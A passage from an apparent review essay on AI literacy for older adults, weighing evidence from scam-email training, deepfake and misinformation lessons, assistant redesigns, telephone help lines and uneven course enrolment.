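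The studies of the two Hong Kong courses measured well-being. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of AI-generated image, story and song creations*, found that participants were less lonely and more satisfied with life after ten lessons. Ho, Tsang and Wong (2026), in *Does Training Elderly to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence Tool*, reported higher scores on an 18-item well-being questionnaire. Meeting the same people for ten or twelve sessions could itself improve mood, so a fair comparison would be a painting or singing class of the same length. Neither result shows that participants became better at recognising a false answer.

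For *How Teacher–Learner–AI collaboration empowers AI literacy of older adults*, Liu and Li (2026) observed lessons at a Chinese school for older people and interviewed three teachers and twelve learners. They found that the teachers, the learners and the AI all shaped the learning. Interviews can help teachers plan a course, but measuring its effect requires a comparison group.

One randomised trial, with adults of various ages, tested short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. It measured which questions people were willing to ask. Being selective about questions is a useful form of caution, but it is different from spotting a wrong answer.

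### Better judgment or more suspicion

Like studies of reliance, tests of a lesson need both true and false material to tell better judgment from general suspicion.

*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) randomly assigned 106 university students and 108 people aged 54 to 81 to one of three groups. The interactive group read a list of common signs of a scam, such as urgency or a misspelling, typed them out from memory and then had to click on two signs in each of three scam emails. Another group only read the list, and a control group got no advice. Before and after this, everyone judged 24 emails, half genuine and half scams.

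| Group | Scams recognised, before → after | Genuine emails recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Older, interactive | 70% → 77% | 56% → 45% |
| Older, read-only | 73% → 80% | 59% → 50% |
| Older, control | 71% → 68% | 62% → 60% |
| Younger, interactive | 69% → 85% | 62% → 48% |
| Younger, read-only | 75% → 79% | 61% → 58% |
| Younger, control | 69% → 65% | 67% → 67% |

Older people in the interactive group caught more scams but also called more genuine emails scams, so their overall accuracy went from 63% to 61%. Researchers separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

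d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of scam emails a person identifies as scams, F is the share of genuine emails they mistake for scams, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell scams from genuine emails has equal H and F, and so a d′ of zero, however suspicious they are. Calculated from the group averages, the older interactive group's d′ was about 0.7 before the lesson and 0.6 after it. Alberts and colleagues found no significant change in sensitivity in either age group, but both groups became more inclined to call any email a scam.

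They see some benefit in this caution, which is reasonable for emails, since ignoring a genuine survey request does little harm. The same shift would do much more harm with an assistant that is usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a lesson changes people's judgments of answers as much as it changed the older interactive group's judgments of emails. People would then catch 0.7 more wrong answers (7% of 10) and reject about 10 more right ones (11% of 90).

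The training may have made participants suspicious because all the practice emails were scams. They learned that scams urge people to click on a link, but a bank's genuine security warning can do the same. Practice with both scams and genuine emails might work better. The signs they learned would be of little use with a chatbot, because its false answers are usually well spelled and don't press the reader to act quickly.

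Teaching people to spot fakes does not have to make them distrust real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested lessons meant to avoid this side effect when teaching people about deepfakes, which are realistic images made or altered by AI. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the experiment, *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, the lessons improved the ability of 1,200 Americans to tell real images from fake ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. The effect was weaker in a later test. The participants were not specifically older people, so the results do not show whether people over 65 would gain as much.

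The evidence on helping older people detect misinformation is mixed. *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection* (Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that included people aged 50 and over. The most promising approach was to show people examples of misleading tactics in advance or correct false claims afterwards, which helped them recognise both true and false content. But some programmes made older participants overconfident or less willing to share true information. Researchers in Australia, writing for Stuff (2026), report that in their work with people aged 55 and over, an hour of media literacy training measurably improved critical thinking.

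Lessons about AI have had conflicting results even with young people. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 study in which, according to its title, a short AI literacy lesson "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". Yazan and colleagues found a link between knowing AI terms and resisting wrong answers, but they did not teach participants those terms, so the link does not show whether lessons help.

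Better detection might also fail to change what people do. In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) finds that older Americans read and share more low-credibility political and health content even though they often identify falsehoods correctly in surveys. Lyons attributes this to motives and circumstances more than to declining ability. If the same is true of AI answers, a person could pass an end-of-course test and still follow a convenient answer at home.

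### Teaching, redesign and human help

The argument for teaching is that people can apply what they learn with one product to others. Seifert recommends that courses move at a flexible pace, build on what people already know, and cover how to ask questions, how to interpret uncertain answers, what to keep private and how to recognise scams and synthetic media. There is better evidence that courses increase confidence or enjoyment than that they improve judgment.

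Some lessons also go out of date. The weekly flyers taught residents which phrases Alexa accepted, but newer assistants need far less exact wording. The lesson that a fluent answer can be false should stay useful for longer.

Who pays for the teaching may also affect what people learn. BetaNews' *OpenAI partners with AARP for new AI training* describes a multi-year collaboration that includes a video on using ChatGPT to spot scams. The video could prevent losses, but it also presents the sponsor's product as the tool for checking. An independent evaluation should include scams that ChatGPT fails to recognise.

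A redesigned assistant can reach people who never attend a class. Users need no training for an assistant to ask which device they have, as GPT-4o did in Sharifi and colleagues' study. But a redesign can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. Yu and colleagues reported better "trust calibration" among Chinese adults over 60 who saw source labels and a reminder to check. They calculated this by putting people's intention to rely on the answer and their intention to check it on the same scale, then subtracting the second from the first. The test included no wrong answers, so a lower score shows only that people were more cautious. A quarter of the people who saw the labels did not report noticing a source prompt.

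Keeping telephone and face-to-face services protects people whether or not they learn to use AI. Seifert argues for keeping them partly on grounds of fairness, and calls the recommendations normative proposals that still need testing. Low use of AI among the very old is good evidence that they need these services, but there is much less evidence on which services work best or what they cost.

A staffed telephone line also makes the other remedies more effective. A course may teach people to doubt an answer about their pension, and a label may remind them to check it, but they still need a reliable person or document to check it with. If nobody answered the line, they would be left searching for another number, which is how some travellers reached fraudsters.

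The right remedy therefore depends partly on the problem. Teaching suits people who want to use an assistant but don't know how, while redesign is better for faults that every user would otherwise have to learn to work around. Neither replaces human help for people who cannot use the system or have good reason not to.

### Who signs up

Courses can widen the gap among older people even when everyone who attends benefits. If a share e of a group enrols and each person gains g points of skill on average, the group's average rises by e × g. The gap between a more skilled group (M) and a less skilled group (L) then changes by

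e(M) × g(M) − e(L) × g(L)

If 20% of the more skilled group enrol in training but only 5% of the less skilled group do, the less skilled attendees must gain four times as much on average as the more skilled attendees to keep the gap from growing.

The study samples suggest that uneven enrolment is a problem. They include the residents who were already online several times a day and the well-educated users of Litti, and all the older participants in Sharifi and colleagues' research had some experience with smart devices. Among the 34 who rated GPT-4o's solutions, those less proficient with mobile devices felt less able to follow them. The people who most need technical help may therefore benefit least from written instructions, even when their original question has been made clear.

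Some programmes do reach people with less money. *Building Digital Literacy In The Older Adult North Nashville Community* (Kim and Maxwell, 2025) describes an eight-week course for 40 older adults from a low-income African American community, who each received a tablet and weekly support from student nurses. Afterwards, they found 17 digital tasks easier than before. The course was not about AI and the study had no control group, but it shows that low-income older adults will enrol when a programme comes to their senior centre and provides the equipment. Whether they keep using the tablets may depend on who pays for the internet connection after the course.

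People who rarely leave home need another approach. *Three Community-Tested Strategies to Increase Hard-to-Reach Older Adults' Digital Health Literacy* (Freddolino, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes strategies developed over four years to reach the oldest, poorest and least educated. In one, trained volunteers visit people who already get meals delivered and coach them at home. Home visits take more volunteer time per person than classes, but they do not depend on people seeing a notice about an AI course and deciding it is meant for them.
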